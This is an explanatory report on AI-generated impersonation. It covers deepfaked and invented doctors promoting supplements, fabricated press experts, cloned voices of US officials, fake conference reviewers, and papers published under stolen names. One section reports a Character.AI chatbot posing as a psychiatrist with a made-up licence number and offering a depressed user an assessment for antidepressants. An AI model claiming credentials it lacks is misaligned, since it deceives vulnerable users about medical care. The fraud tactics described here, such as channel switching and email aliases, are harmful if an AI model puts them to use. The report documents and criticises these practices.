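The false claim also falls within the scientist's own field. A careful viewer might wonder why a child health researcher was discussing the menopause, but would expect an astronomer to discuss a comet. As with Shaw, the Australian endocrinologist, looking up the expert's credentials would only reassure the viewer. Viewers would naturally check Loeb's own channel to see whether he had said these things, but the fake was posing as that channel. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* expressly forbids using someone's AI-generated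 likeness or voice to imply that they own or authorise a channel's content.

Smaller distortions are probably harder to catch, because a mostly accurate lecture gives an informed viewer less to object to. Neil deGrasse Tyson, an American astrophysicist and broadcaster, says that fake clips of him typically misrepresent his message by only about 15%, according to ISPR's *Neil deGrasse Tyson shows how AI deepfakes can be used to mislead* (2025), though this figure is his impression and not a measurement. *Deepfakes and the War on Truth with Bogdan Botezatu*, an episode of Tyson's own programme, StarTalk, includes the story of how the actor Terry Crews texted him about a Big Bang video without realising it was fake.

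Academics outside the sciences have this problem too. The OECD's *US Academic Targeted by AI-Generated Deepfake Videos* (2026) records months of effort to remove hundreds of fake videos of John Mearsheimer, who studies international relations.

### Taiwan and Belgium

Da-Wen Lu, a glaucoma specialist at a military teaching hospital in Taipei, has dealt with impostors since at least 2022, when scammers used his identity to sell eye drops that would supposedly cure almost any eye disease. In March 2026 they returned with several AI-edited versions of him promoting supplements for dry eyes and the heart. Patients brought the products to his clinic to ask whether they should take them. Lu told Wei-Ting Chen that "it never ends", although he has issued public denials and gone to the police, and his hospital has held press conferences.

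The Taiwan FactCheck Center looked up the domain registrations of three websites that sold the same products under Lu's name. The owners had registered each domain for only one year and used privacy services to hide their identities. Two registrations listed Chinese provinces and the third listed Arizona. Many of the products that reached Lu's clinic had labels naming factories in China. The labels and registrations suggest that the operators live in China, but they are not strong evidence, because a scammer can put a false address on either.

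Jin-Shing Chen, chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital, estimates that more than a dozen campaigns have used his name. In one video, a deepfake of him promotes herbal lozenges that supposedly reverse pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and offers NT$100,000 of his own money to help more patients afford them. The news anchor who presents the story is also a deepfake. Chen has put up a large notice outside his clinic saying that he does not sell medicine.

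In Belgium, the university hospital UZ Gent warned the public in August 2026 about AI videos in which its doctors seemed to recommend supplements and medicines. Newsmonkey's *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes* (2026) reports that one of the people copied, Professor Piet Hoebeke, had gone to the police and was discussing further legal action with the hospital. Newsmonkey calls the videos the third major incident in Belgium within six months. Earlier fakes copied Marc Van Ranst and Geert Meyfroidt of UZ Leuven, another university hospital, and showed Meyfroidt recommending a homeopathic slimming product. A Belgian doctors' association had issued a warning in April.

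UZ Leuven had trouble with impostors before anyone reported copies of those two doctors. Its *Fake advertising on social media* (2025) warned about Facebook and Instagram adverts that used the hospital's name and logo. Scammers in Taiwan also used doctors' names and photographs years before they had convincing video.

SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026) describes two further cases. Radboudumc, a university hospital in the Netherlands, has asked the public to report fakes of its staff. In New Zealand, the ophthalmologist Divya Perumal could not get Meta's reporting form to accept her complaint.

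### Why nobody has a reliable count

The known cases came to light because somebody noticed them and told a journalist, a fact-checker or an employer. Full Fact found eight fake videos of Selbie while investigating the account that had copied Taylor-Robinson, and Selbie might never have heard about them otherwise. Taylor-Robinson had a university press office and a health charity to help him. Famous people have fans who email them about fakes, and Loeb received hundreds of these emails. A hospital doctor copied in a language that few fact-checkers read may have nobody looking out for fakes. Radboudumc's *Increase in deepfakes also affects healthcare providers* asks the public to help because it is difficult to catch every fake.

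People also count different things. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Doctors Spread Health Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) treats many supplement videos across several platforms as one incident, and the hundreds of fake Mearsheimer videos are one incident too. Science Feedback counted accounts, and Jin-Shing Chen counts campaigns. These numbers can't be meaningfully added together, and a rise in any of them could just mean that more people had started looking.

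Platforms have better data, but the figures they publish measure something else. TikTok told Science Feedback that it removed 99.3% of violating content before anyone reported it, citing its figures for the third quarter of 2025. That percentage covers only content that TikTok eventually removed, so it could still be 99.3% if TikTok took down 1,000 videos and missed another 1,000. It also covers every kind of violation, so it provides very little information about copied doctors.

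Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports on a broader survey by Hallam, a digital marketing agency, which found AI-generated content in 40% of top health-related videos on TikTok. For the search term "health tips", Hallam classed 84% of videos as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Those categories can include videos of invented doctors and videos that real doctors made with the help of AI, so the survey cannot show how often people copy real experts.

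A proper estimate would need a random sample of videos from the platforms and a way to check whether each doctor shown is a real person. Detection software can help show that a voice is synthetic, but someone still has to recognise the person in the video and ask them whether it is genuine. Even on the single account that copied Taylor-Robinson, Full Fact found possible deepfakes of people it could not identify.

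## Invented doctors, press experts and chatbots

*O médico que teve imagem clonada por IA para vender curas milagrosas* (Toledo, 2026) reports that Hélio Brasileiro, an ear, nose and throat specialist in Brazil, went to the police about YouTube channels that had used his image after he saw a BBC News Brasil report about fake doctors on the site. Other Brazilian channels featured two invented doctors, "Dr Tanaka" and "Dr Adriano Fonseca", so there was no real doctor who could recognise his own face and complain.

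An invented expert is safer for the maker than a copied one, because a copied doctor has a clear right to complain under a platform's rules against impersonation. Likeness detection searches uploads for the face or voice of an enrolled person, and an invented doctor cannot be enrolled. Inventing people is also cheap. Antipov (2026) reports in *У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела* that the Guardian journalist Rebecca Seal set up an online supplement shop, which never opened, and 12 virtual characters to advertise it in one working day, for less than £100 and without special technical skills.

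A maker who invents a doctor gives up a real doctor's fame and entry in a medical register. Having no real person to complain also protects the maker less than it seems, because such complaints often achieve little. TikTok took more than six weeks to ban the account that copied Taylor-Robinson.

### Who complains when nobody was copied

In July 2026, BBC News Brasil published its findings on 29 Portuguese-language channels of fake doctors with more than 70 million views, which it had identified using data from the non-profit CTRL+Z. In September, the Brazilian government asked YouTube to remove or label videos from 97 profiles, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Government Acts Against AI-Generated Fake Medical Content on YouTube* (2026). By 1 October, Google, which owns YouTube, had removed 46 channels, according to Monteiro de Barros's *Google remove 46 canais do YouTube que usavam IA para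 criar médicos* (2026).

Two Brazilian institutes also sued Google for R$100 million. On 25 November a São Paulo judge, Andrea de Abreu, called that sum excessive and ordered the company to pay R$2 million, about €330,000, for "collective moral damage". This means harm to the public as a whole, so the institutes did not need to show that anyone had stolen a real doctor's face. Toledo (2026), in *Google é multado em R$ 2 mi por canais com falsos médicos*, reports that Google denied any unlawful act and argued that it could not suspend entire channels or monitor such content automatically and continuously, and that doing so could violate freedom of expression.

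The judge also ordered Google to take down 14 channels that were still online after the earlier removals. Google had argued that the channels were not manifestly illegal, according to El Folio's *Brasil condena a Google por falsos médicos con IA en YouTube* (2026), and it can still appeal.

### 1,046 channels on YouTube

The Brazilian channels are part of a much larger business. Maldita.es' *YouTube’s fake doctors* (2026) covers 1,046 channels that used AI to spread health advice, almost all of it through invented doctors. The Spanish fact-checkers used an automated scraping tool to collect the channels, which were in 33 languages. Together, the channels had more than 23.7 million subscribers and had published about 96,400 videos, with almost 1.84 billion views.

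The method section gives the subscriber count as over 1.8 billion. This looks like a mistake, because that figure fits the view count and is about 76 times the subscriber count in the main text.

Dividing views by videos gives a mean of about 19,000 views per video, but a typical video probably had far fewer. If one video in a hundred had 1.8 million views and the other 99 had 1,000 each, the mean would also be about 19,000. YouTube audiences tend to be uneven in this way, and the study contains some signs of it. One channel, remediosincreibles, had more than 1.6 million subscribers, while the mean was about 23,000. A single video by "Dr Richard Ben" had over 430,000 views in less than three months. The median, which half the videos exceed, would be more informative, but Maldita.es does not give one.

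More than 77% of the channels dated from January 2025 or later. Subtracting these newer channels' totals from the totals for the whole list gives approximate figures for the older channels.

| Created | Channels | Subscribers | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to July 2026 | 809 | Over 13 million | Over 62,000 |
| Before 2025 | 237 | About 10.7 million | About 34,000 |

The older channels make up 23% of the list but have about 45% of the subscribers. They have had longer to grow, and some may have attracted their audience with other material. The oldest account, which now features "Dr" Nieves Martínez, dates from July 2006, long before such avatars existed, so its lifetime views could include views of videos unrelated to fake doctors.

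The 77% figure suggests rapid growth but may overstate it. Some of the listed channels had disappeared by 31 July 2026, and any that YouTube removed in earlier years could not have been on the list. A list of surviving channels would contain mostly new ones even if people had opened the same number every year. Maldita.es also does not explain how it confirmed that each channel used AI, though many of the examples are obvious or carry YouTube's own label.

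The characters advertise their experience. "Dr Vega", for instance, claims to have spent more than ten years in an emergency department. The boldest promises often appear only in the thumbnail, the small picture that viewers click on. Richard Ben promised in a thumbnail that "100 per cent of cancer" would disappear within 24 hours, but the video was about daily habits to prevent cancer after the age of 50. A moderator who watched only the video could easily miss the false promise.

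To see how YouTube would handle such thumbnails, the fact-checkers reported 20 videos, each from a different channel with a fake oncologist. Maldita.es' *100% of cancer will disappear in 24 hours* reports that YouTube acknowledged the complaints and sometimes asked for more information, but all 20 videos were still online 72 hours later. Three days is a fairly short deadline, but YouTube's reviewers did not have to work out whether the oncologist was real, because its rules already forbid claims of a guaranteed cancer cure outside approved treatment.

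Some channels sell monthly memberships, guides or books, or ask for donations. Using outside tools, Maldita.es also found that 45% of the channels were receiving a share of the revenue from adverts on their videos, so YouTube was earning money from those channels too.

A South Korean survey is better evidence of what viewers are likely to come across, because it started with popular videos rather than a search for fakes. The Korea Health Promotion Institute, a public body, examined the 100 most viewed YouTube videos on health in old age posted in April 2026. It found that 42 used AI and 24 impersonated doctors or other experts, four times the number that featured real experts (six). The survey covers only one subject in one month. 김 (2026), in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?*, reports that Google Korea then reviewed 100 videos from 51 channels, closed ten channels and deleted their 31 videos. It also added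 missing AI labels to 13 videos and stopped ten from earning money.

Jonathan Jarry of McGill University in Canada tried to interview the people behind one such channel, whose English-language videos featured a white doctor. Someone replied to his email in Vietnamese, asking, "What can we help each other develop?" Jarry says in *How AI videos are deceiving Canadians with medical misinformation* that the studies the videos cited as evidence were invented too. YouTube later removed a channel called Senior Secrets in response to his research.

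### Grandmothers, surgeons and courtrooms

On Facebook, invented grandparents, coaches, Amish characters and healers have more followers than invented doctors. Of the 232 accounts that Maldita.es found there, 37 pose as doctors and 47 are pages that post remedies and recipes, often with pictures of AI-generated doctors. The other 148 feature those more popular characters and have 70.7 million of the 81.5 million followers, an average of about 480,000 per account, compared with roughly 130,000 for the first two groups.

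Most of those 81.5 million followers are not following an invented doctor, since a character such as a grandmother who recommends boiled ginger for creaking knees claims no medical credential. Natalia Martín, a psychologist who advised Maldita.es, says that people who distrust medicine or have had bad experiences with it may find relatable figures more credible. If so, some sellers might respond to stricter checks on medical titles by replacing invented doctors with characters like the grandmother.

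Maldita.es gathered its Facebook data between 24 and 28 August 2026. The researchers found some accounts in users' feeds and others by searching those accounts' followers, so the list probably favours connected accounts. They looked for watermarks from video generators and errors such as impossible figures and unreadable text to identify AI content. The follower total counts a person once for every account they follow.

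The operators put little effort into some of the characters. One profile was named "Dra Barbara" but had a picture labelled "Dr K. Smith". Eleven accounts shared the same email address or phone number, which suggests a common owner. "Dr Alejandro Gómez" told viewers that four fruits starve cancer cells and offered an ebook to anyone who commented "NATURAL". Many did, and having many comments also makes a post look popular. The "Dr Benjamin Brooks" page linked to a website that asked for a phone number and, according to its small print, charged €1.45 per text message.

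In January 2026, Indicator reported on more than two dozen accounts with synthetic doctors and other medical professionals on Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Together they had over 8.5 million followers, including 1.3 million for "Dr. John Valentine", an avatar in surgical scrubs. Valentine claimed that soaking the feet in hydrogen peroxide before bed would reset the immune system by morning. When Taylor Coffman, an actor who writes about health, told a relative that this was quackery, the relative replied that "this is a doctor and you're not". Antipov notes that some fake specialists on Instagram have verification badges.

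Invented professionals can attract an audience in law too. Indicator identified 24 YouTube channels that mainly or exclusively posted AI-generated courtroom, legal or police bodycam videos. Together they had over 1.7 billion views, nearly as many as Maldita.es counted across more than 1,000 health channels. Indicator excluded another channel, with 800 million views, because that channel had only recently switched to AI legal videos. If Maldita.es had taken the same precaution, its total would be easier to interpret.

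Much of this legal material is closer to drama than to advice. The channels typically show made-up trials or arrests that provoke anger or sympathy, and viewers who believe them may be misinformed about the courts. Two other channels impersonated a real lawyer, former US special counsel Jack Smith. In videos with more than a million views, the fake Smith sat at a desk and warned of legal trouble for Donald Trump and his allies. Some legal channels displayed YouTube's label for altered or synthetic content, but others omitted it, used it inconsistently or described AI videos as "Auto-dubbed".

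### Experts invented for the press

Readers are more likely to trust an invented expert quoted in a newspaper than one on a YouTube channel, because they reasonably assume that a journalist has checked the source. But the people who invent these experts usually want links from the newspaper's website, since search engines tend to rank a site higher if respected sites link to it. A company therefore benefits when a newspaper quotes its "expert" and links to its shop, even if no reader follows the advice.

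AI makes this easy to do in bulk. Journalists on a deadline post requests for comment on services that connect them with experts, and a language model can answer every request within minutes. Pressflow, one of these services, told the trade publication Press Gazette that it had rejected 25 of 37 applicants during one surge in applications because it doubted they were authentic. One was a nutritionist whose company portrait showed her behind what appeared to be a three-foot banana.

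*Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared over 1,000 times in the British media. "Barbara Santini", supposedly a psychiatrist, worked for a sex toy shop and appeared dozens of times. Three related companies, MyJobQuote, PriceYourJob and HomeHow, supplied more than 20 experts on subjects such as gardening and interior design. None of them had a social media profile or offered a way to book their services, which is odd for people who supposedly make a living from those services.

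Press Gazette and the marketing agency NeoMam Studios made a more systematic check of 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five British newspapers. Waugh and Ponsford (2026) report in *Faces of fakery* that 24 of the experts, about one in ten, did not exist, could not be traced or had no name in the article. This share can't be applied to the British press as a whole, because Press Gazette chose papers in which its earlier research had found fakes and searched for phrases such as "expert warns", which are common in articles based on press releases.

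NeoMam's *The rise of untraceable experts in UK press* gives a much higher figure, one in three, for tabloid articles that originated with public relations firms. The agency looked for each expert on the company's website, then on trade and review sites, then on social media. It classed people as untraceable if it found nothing, or if it found them but no evidence of the expertise they claimed. The figure can therefore include real people who may be poor sources, such as a carpet seller who gives advice on pest control.

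Press Gazette questioned "Jessica Leoni", who comments on infidelity for the dating website Illicit Encounters, because her published photograph also appeared under the names of porn actresses. It removed her from its list after the company said that it had not supplied the photograph and that Leoni had worked in the business for 14 years. A false photograph is good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the person doesn't exist.

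The travel company Global Work and Travel admitted that its much-quoted writer "Jessie Chambers" did not exist. It called her "an editorial byline and representative voice" for its staff and said that people reviewed all the advice. The advice may well be sound, but readers would still have assumed it came from one traveller's experience when it came from a marketing department.

Newspapers can remove the articles and check sources more carefully. The Sun deleted five of the seven articles Press Gazette questioned and declined to comment. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, said many of the fakes predated its stricter policies. It has created a directory of trusted public relations agencies, but told Press Gazette that even well-established agencies had recently sent it fake quotes. Calling the expert or checking with a professional register would be more reliable, if a journalist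 has time.

Sometimes the invented person writes the article. Press Gazette found four financial journalists who may not be real and had promoted particular cryptocurrencies in Forbes, HuffPost and other outlets (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto*). A false byline is probably more useful to a promoter than a false quotation, because the writer controls the whole article.

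Other fakes may come from the publisher's own software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that the site News-USA Today had quoted five non-existent EFF experts in two months. EFF suspects that sites like this either let AI make up such people or invent them deliberately. Giving an invented expert a real employer is riskier, because the employer knows its own staff and has a reason to object.

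Real people can also be credited with words that AI made up. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?*, the publisher Mediahuis suspended its journalism fellow, Vandermeersch, over careless use of AI. He had attributed invented quotations to eight commentators, academics and journalists, and 15 of the 53 posts in his newsletter contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotes. One of the eight wrote the article, in which they denied the quotation attributed to them.

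### A chatbot with a licence number

Chatbots can make the false claim themselves when answering a question. Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI began when an investigator from the state's licensing agency opened an account and searched for "psychiatry". WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reports that the search produced many characters, including one described as a "doctor of psychiatry".

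Stempel (2026) reports in *Pennsylvania sues Character AI, says chatbot poses as doctors* that the investigator posed as a patient with depression. The investigator asked "Emilie", the character with the fabricated licence number, whether it could do an assessment for antidepressants. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* quotes the answer: "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

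Pennsylvania wants the court to stop Character.AI's chatbots from practising medicine unlawfully. Governor Josh Shapiro called the lawsuit the first of its kind by a US governor. Texas had already begun investigating Character.AI chatbots that posed as mental health professionals, and Kentucky had sued over alleged harm to children, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports.

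TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* describes the service as a platform where users create characters for entertainment. This suggests the obvious defence that the characters are fiction, and novelists are not prosecuted for writing about psychiatrists. But a character in a novel does not ask readers about their symptoms or offer to assess them for medication, and a user with depression may want help rather than a story.

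It is also hard to say who the impostor is. A user may create a psychiatrist character without mentioning a licence, and the language model may then make up a licence number because it fits the part, so nobody planned the false claim. But Character.AI is in a better position to prevent this than YouTube is with its fake doctors, because Character.AI's own software produces each reply. The company could block every character from claiming to hold a professional licence, without deciding which characters are harmful.

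The AMA wants a broader rule of this kind. Shannon Curtis, who works on the association's AI policy, told Narang (*American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk*, 2026) that chatbots should not be allowed to claim to be licensed professionals or to provide equivalent services. The ban on claiming equivalent services would matter for a product like Doctronic, whose makers already say it has no licence.

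### Grammarly's Expert Review

Grammarly, a program that corrects spelling and grammar, used real people's names in a feature called Expert Review. Its parent company, now called Superhuman, launched the feature for paying users in August 2025. Users pasted in a piece of writing, and the software offered AI-generated comments "inspired by" well-known scholars and authors, some of them dead. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* reports that the software chose the experts to suit the subject and that the company had not asked their permission.

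The words "inspired by" make this less deceptive than a deepfake, since a careful user could tell that the scholar had not read the essay. But the company could have offered the same comments without a name. It presumably added one because advice seems more valuable when it comes from a distinguished professor, and the professor had no say in the advice.

Superhuman said the tool offered suggestions based on published work, drawing on publicly available information from other companies' language models. Pixel Envy's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit* points out that the feature had been available since August without attracting notice, which probably means few people used it. The experts were unlikely to find out, because they would have had to pay for the software and submit a text on their own subject.

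The feature did not last long once the people it named found out about it. Wired reported on it on 4 March 2026, in an article quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. Superhuman had withdrawn it by 12 March, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). Many of the people named were journalists, including the editor-in-chief of The Verge, a technology news site, and they were unusually well placed to complain publicly.

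*Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors* reports that a proposed class action, filed in the United States on 11 March, alleges that the company used hundreds of experts' names without consent. beSpacific's *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission* reproduces a statement in which Ailian Gan, Superhuman's director of product management, apologised and said "we clearly missed the mark". The company plans to redesign the feature so that experts can decide whether and how it represents them.

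## Impersonation of officials and of researchers in publishing

Some impersonators need to deceive only a few people. They leave a voicemail for a foreign minister or fill in a journal's submission form, and the public rarely sees it. The person they impersonate may not find out either, because colleagues won't come across a private message as they might a TikTok video. These impostors usually want access to an account or influence over which research gets published, rather than a quick sale.

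### Cloned voices of American officials

On 15 May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of their targets were current or former senior officials or those officials' contacts. After building rapport, the impostor might suggest moving to another messaging platform and send a malicious link that gave access to the target's account. Each hijacked account gives the impostor another identity to use and more people to approach. On 23 June the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre published *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025).

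The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), published on 19 December, dates the activity to at least 2023, earlier than the first American warning suggested. The impostors posed as members of Congress and as state, White House and Cabinet officials, and also contacted officials' relatives and acquaintances. They typically opened with a text message about a subject the target knew well, then almost immediately asked to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There they might discuss trade policy, offer a meeting with the president or mention that a company was considering the target for its board. A former official could plausibly receive such an offer and not mention it to anyone who might spot the fraud.

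Some impostors asked for a passport copy, a transfer to a foreign bank or an introduction to someone else. Others asked for an authentication code that would let them sync their own device with the target's contact list. Neither warning gives the number of people deceived or separates cloned-voice messages from text-only ones.

The best-documented case is the impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that someone opened a Signal account in mid-June 2025 with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". Signal users choose their own display names, so the name did not prove control of that email address. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent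 one a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The State Department told its embassies that the impostor had used AI and probably wanted information or access to accounts.

In *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, Lee (2025) quotes an official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Outsiders cannot confirm this assessment because the official spoke anonymously and the department did not name the recipients. Neither news report explains how the department knew that AI had produced the voice.

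Someone impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, called and texted politicians and business executives. The impersonator seemed to have obtained the contacts in her personal phone. Some recipients heard a voice like hers, which The Wall Street Journal said AI may have generated.

CBS News also describes a separate campaign, starting in April 2025, in which hackers posed as a State Department official who did not exist. Industry investigators linked the hackers to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers invited activists, journalists, think tank scholars and former department staff to a meeting, and tried to get them to connect an outside application to their Gmail accounts, which would almost certainly have given the hackers lasting access to their email. CBS News does not mention AI in this campaign. An invented name at a real department may work as well as a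 cloned voice if the target has never met the official.

Switching apps may also give the target less chance to check. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, argues that fraudsters deliberately shorten the time for checking and occupy the channels a victim might use to do it. The main example is a finance employee in Hong Kong who transferred about HK$200 million in January 2024 after an email and a video conference with deepfaked colleagues. Ashraf predicts that victims have less time to decide when a fraud switches channels more often, but has analysed only this one case in detail, so the prediction is untested.

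The FBI recommends agreeing on a secret word with relatives in advance, and finding the official's phone number independently and calling it. Calling that number works no matter how good the voice clone is. Ashraf expects criminals to respond by intercepting the calls, which would be much harder than leaving a voicemail.

Impostors also imitate officials in public. In July 2026 the FBI described AI-generated videos on social media that appeared to show one of its senior leaders encouraging people to report scams on a website. The site imitated the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and asked for a name, contact details, the type of scam and the amount lost. A fraudster could use these answers to contact the same victims again and offer to recover their money.

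Deepfakes of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, showed that the likenesses of health officials can be useful to supplement sellers. A deepfake of a serving official could be more dangerous because it could appear to issue an official health instruction.

### Fake reviewers at AI conferences

In peer review, other specialists judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Someone who poses as a reviewer may therefore be able to recommend their own work. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes how people tried this on OpenReview, a non-profit platform that handles reviewing for most leading AI conferences. OpenReview's staff investigated in early 2024 and again in April 2025, and found 94 profiles with false identities. The paper does not report that the impostors used AI.

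These conferences accept only about 15–25% of submissions, so a favourable review is valuable. Large ones need thousands of reviewers within days and recruit many of them through online forms. A dishonest author would fill in the form with another researcher's name, university and publications, but give an email address the author controlled. The organisers then checked whether the named researcher was qualified and found that they were.

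Reviewers say which papers they would like to review, and software assigns papers using these preferences and the reviewers' profiles. The impostor could ask for the paper they had submitted under their real name, or tailor the false profile to match it. If assigned the paper, they could praise their own work. Some people created several false profiles to improve their chances, and others traded favourable reviews with an accomplice.

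OpenReview had sent confirmation links to all 94 email addresses, and someone had clicked every one. Two addresses used the domains of defunct institutions, but the other 92 belonged to reputable universities. Many universities let members and visitors create aliases, extra addresses that deliver to an existing inbox. An impostor with a university account could create an alias that resembled the name of someone else there, or ask a friend at another university to do it, so that the address matched the university in the stolen profile. Shah and colleagues suggest that universities should be suspicious when someone creates an alias in another person's name, such as one beginning "alan.turing".

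Nobody knows how common fake reviewer profiles are. In *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025), an article from Retraction Watch, a site that covers research misconduct, Shah estimates that about one reviewer profile in 200 could be fake. The estimate comes from Shah's experience, not a random sample. At that rate, a conference with 10,000 reviewers would have 50 impostors. Shah also says OpenReview blocked all 94 profiles before they could do any real damage. An undetected impostor could return the following year because many conferences automatically import their old reviewer lists.

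Journals that let authors suggest reviewers have a similar weakness. Seadle, of Humboldt University in Berlin, describes how an author can name a real scientist with relevant expertise but supply a false email address, so the editor's invitation goes to the author or an accomplice. Fraudsters submitted dozens of reviews to the journal *Science of the Total Environment* under the name of Michael Bertram, an ecotoxicologist. The journal's publisher, Elsevier, has retracted 22 papers.

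An editor's account is more useful to an impersonator than a reviewer's, because editors make the final decision. A university investigation in Hong Kong found that a professor had used a former student's email account to edit special issues of two journals, according to Retraction Watch. The reports of this case and Bertram's do not mention AI.

### Papers under stolen names

In December 2023, the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* published "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" under the name of Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, who had not written it. After a colleague asked him to summarise the article for a newsletter, Spinellis downloaded the journal's entire website and analysed its 220 articles.

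The fake article listed genuine references but never cited them in the text, so Spinellis (2025), in *False authorship*, ranked the articles by their number of in-text citations and examined the 53 with the fewest. At least 48 appeared to be AI-generated. Turnitin, a commercial detection service, gave five articles from this group AI scores of 82% to 100%. The ten articles with the most in-text citations all seemed to be written by humans, and the five of these that he submitted to Turnitin scored below 20%.

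Together, the reading and the scores are strong evidence that the journal published AI-generated articles. Spinellis deliberately examined the most suspicious articles, so the results do not show that nine in ten of the journal's articles were AI-generated. Detection software and human judgment can also be wrong about an individual article.

The journal probably used respected names as advertising. It charged authors $500 per article, and its first five articles all carried the names of researchers at well-known universities. Two of its supposed authors had died several years before publication. Many of the contact addresses were wrong, which would have made it harder for readers to alert the real researchers.

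Spinellis found these misattributed papers only among the journal's first 52 articles, so they made up at most about a quarter of the total, although Dominy (2026), in *Identity Theft in Academia*, calls them the predominant group. The journal may have stopped misattributing papers once it had enough paying authors. Other AI-generated articles probably helped real people pad their CVs, and one author told Spinellis that the editors might be offering ready-made articles to people willing to add their names.

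Spinellis also tested how much work such an article takes to produce. With prompts totalling 67 words, he got ChatGPT to write 1,900 words on one of the journal's topics, about as long as the article published under his name.

Removing the fake article was harder. After Spinellis complained publicly, the journal's website disappeared, then returned without the article. The article's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper, remained valid. A copy on another website was still the first result in a Google Scholar search for "Spinellis business".

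NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) describes a network of fake journals that published more than a hundred AI-generated papers in a few months. Some of the papers carried the names of professors who knew nothing about them, including Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University. The paper attributed to Dhar also appeared on his Google Scholar profile, where a careful reader might check whether he wrote it.

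In April 2026 the American cardiologist Eric Topol found his name on a paper about AI in digital health. Retraction Watch's *Journal goes dark after impersonating Eric Topol and others* reports that five of the six listed authors had never seen the paper. The site could not find anyone who matched the sixth. Topol thought AI had probably written the paper, but this is unconfirmed. Some initials and affiliations were wrong, and the publisher claimed to be British but was not in the UK business registry.

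Its website went offline within hours of Topol's post on X about the paper. Dominy points out that choosing someone with more than a million followers was a mistake. The publicity also hurt two researchers, Zarnie Khadjesari and Angelo Rossi-Mori, whom the journal had listed as editors without their knowledge. People took them for accomplices, and Khadjesari had to defend herself on social media.

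People also put researchers' names on fake articles without using AI. Retraction Watch describes how Steffen Barra, a forensic psychiatry researcher in Germany, searched for his own name and found it on an article plagiarised from a company that sells online courses. Plagiarism software can catch copied text, but it usually misses a new article written by a chatbot. Laertis Ikonomou, of the University at Buffalo, asked a journal to remove a commentary published under his name that he had never seen. The journal demanded $500, then left the commentary up and replaced his name with another.

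Sometimes the person responsible is a co-author or relative. Retraction Watch's *When you discover you're an author on a paper you've never seen* describes how a visiting fellow added the German climate scientist Jan Cermak to a paper on air pollution in India without his knowledge. The lead author had given the journal an incorrect email address for Cermak, so he had no chance to object before publication. The journal retracted the paper. A father in China put his daughter's name on more than 100 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and continued after she asked him to stop. Retraction Watch does not mention AI in any of these four cases.

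Invented experts appear in academic publishing as well as in newspapers. A researcher, O'Brien, found that a preprint citing her work was a reworded version of a paper she had written with two colleagues. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports that the preprint's six listed authors did not exist, though three had the same university affiliations as the real authors. One of O'Brien's colleagues thought the text read as though ChatGPT had rephrased it.

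404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* covers a study in which researchers searched academic databases for names that language models often invent, such as "Elena Vasquez". They found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, an online repository, citing journals that did not exist. A repeated name is a good clue that AI was involved, but a real researcher could easily have the same name.

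### What publishers check

A journal needs to know who is submitting a paper and whether that person is a genuine researcher. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report from STM, an international association of publishers, treats these as separate problems. It found most publishers asked for little more than a working email address. Lloyd's *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (2026) says relatively little has changed since. Lloyd helped with STM's work and runs a company that sells identity services, so he has a commercial interest in stricter checks.

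Many journals ask for an ORCID iD, a number that researchers register for once and can use with any publisher. An ORCID record can include trust markers, which are details an organisation has confirmed, such as a university post.

| Check | What it confirms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Link sent to any email address | The user controls the inbox | The user's real name |
| University email address | A university provided the inbox | An alias in someone else's name, or the user's actual role |
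| University login | The university recognises the account | The user's name, if the university withholds it, or a borrowed account |
| ORCID iD | The user controls that ORCID record | The user's legal identity, or a duplicate record |
| ORCID trust marker | An organisation supports a particular claim | A false claim by a dishonest organisation |
| Passport or driving licence | The user's legal identity | Whether the user is a researcher |

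STM asked 12 publishers which methods they saw most often in fraud investigations. Fake email addresses from non-institutional services came first, and STM suggested that requiring confirmed institutional identities could be a defence. Shah's findings make this less convincing, because 92 of the 94 fake reviewers had university addresses. Fraudsters may use a free account where a journal accepts one and create an alias only where it does not.

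Dishonest people using their own email addresses came second in the survey. They would pass an identity check, but the check could still deter some of them, because the publisher would know whom to report to an employer.

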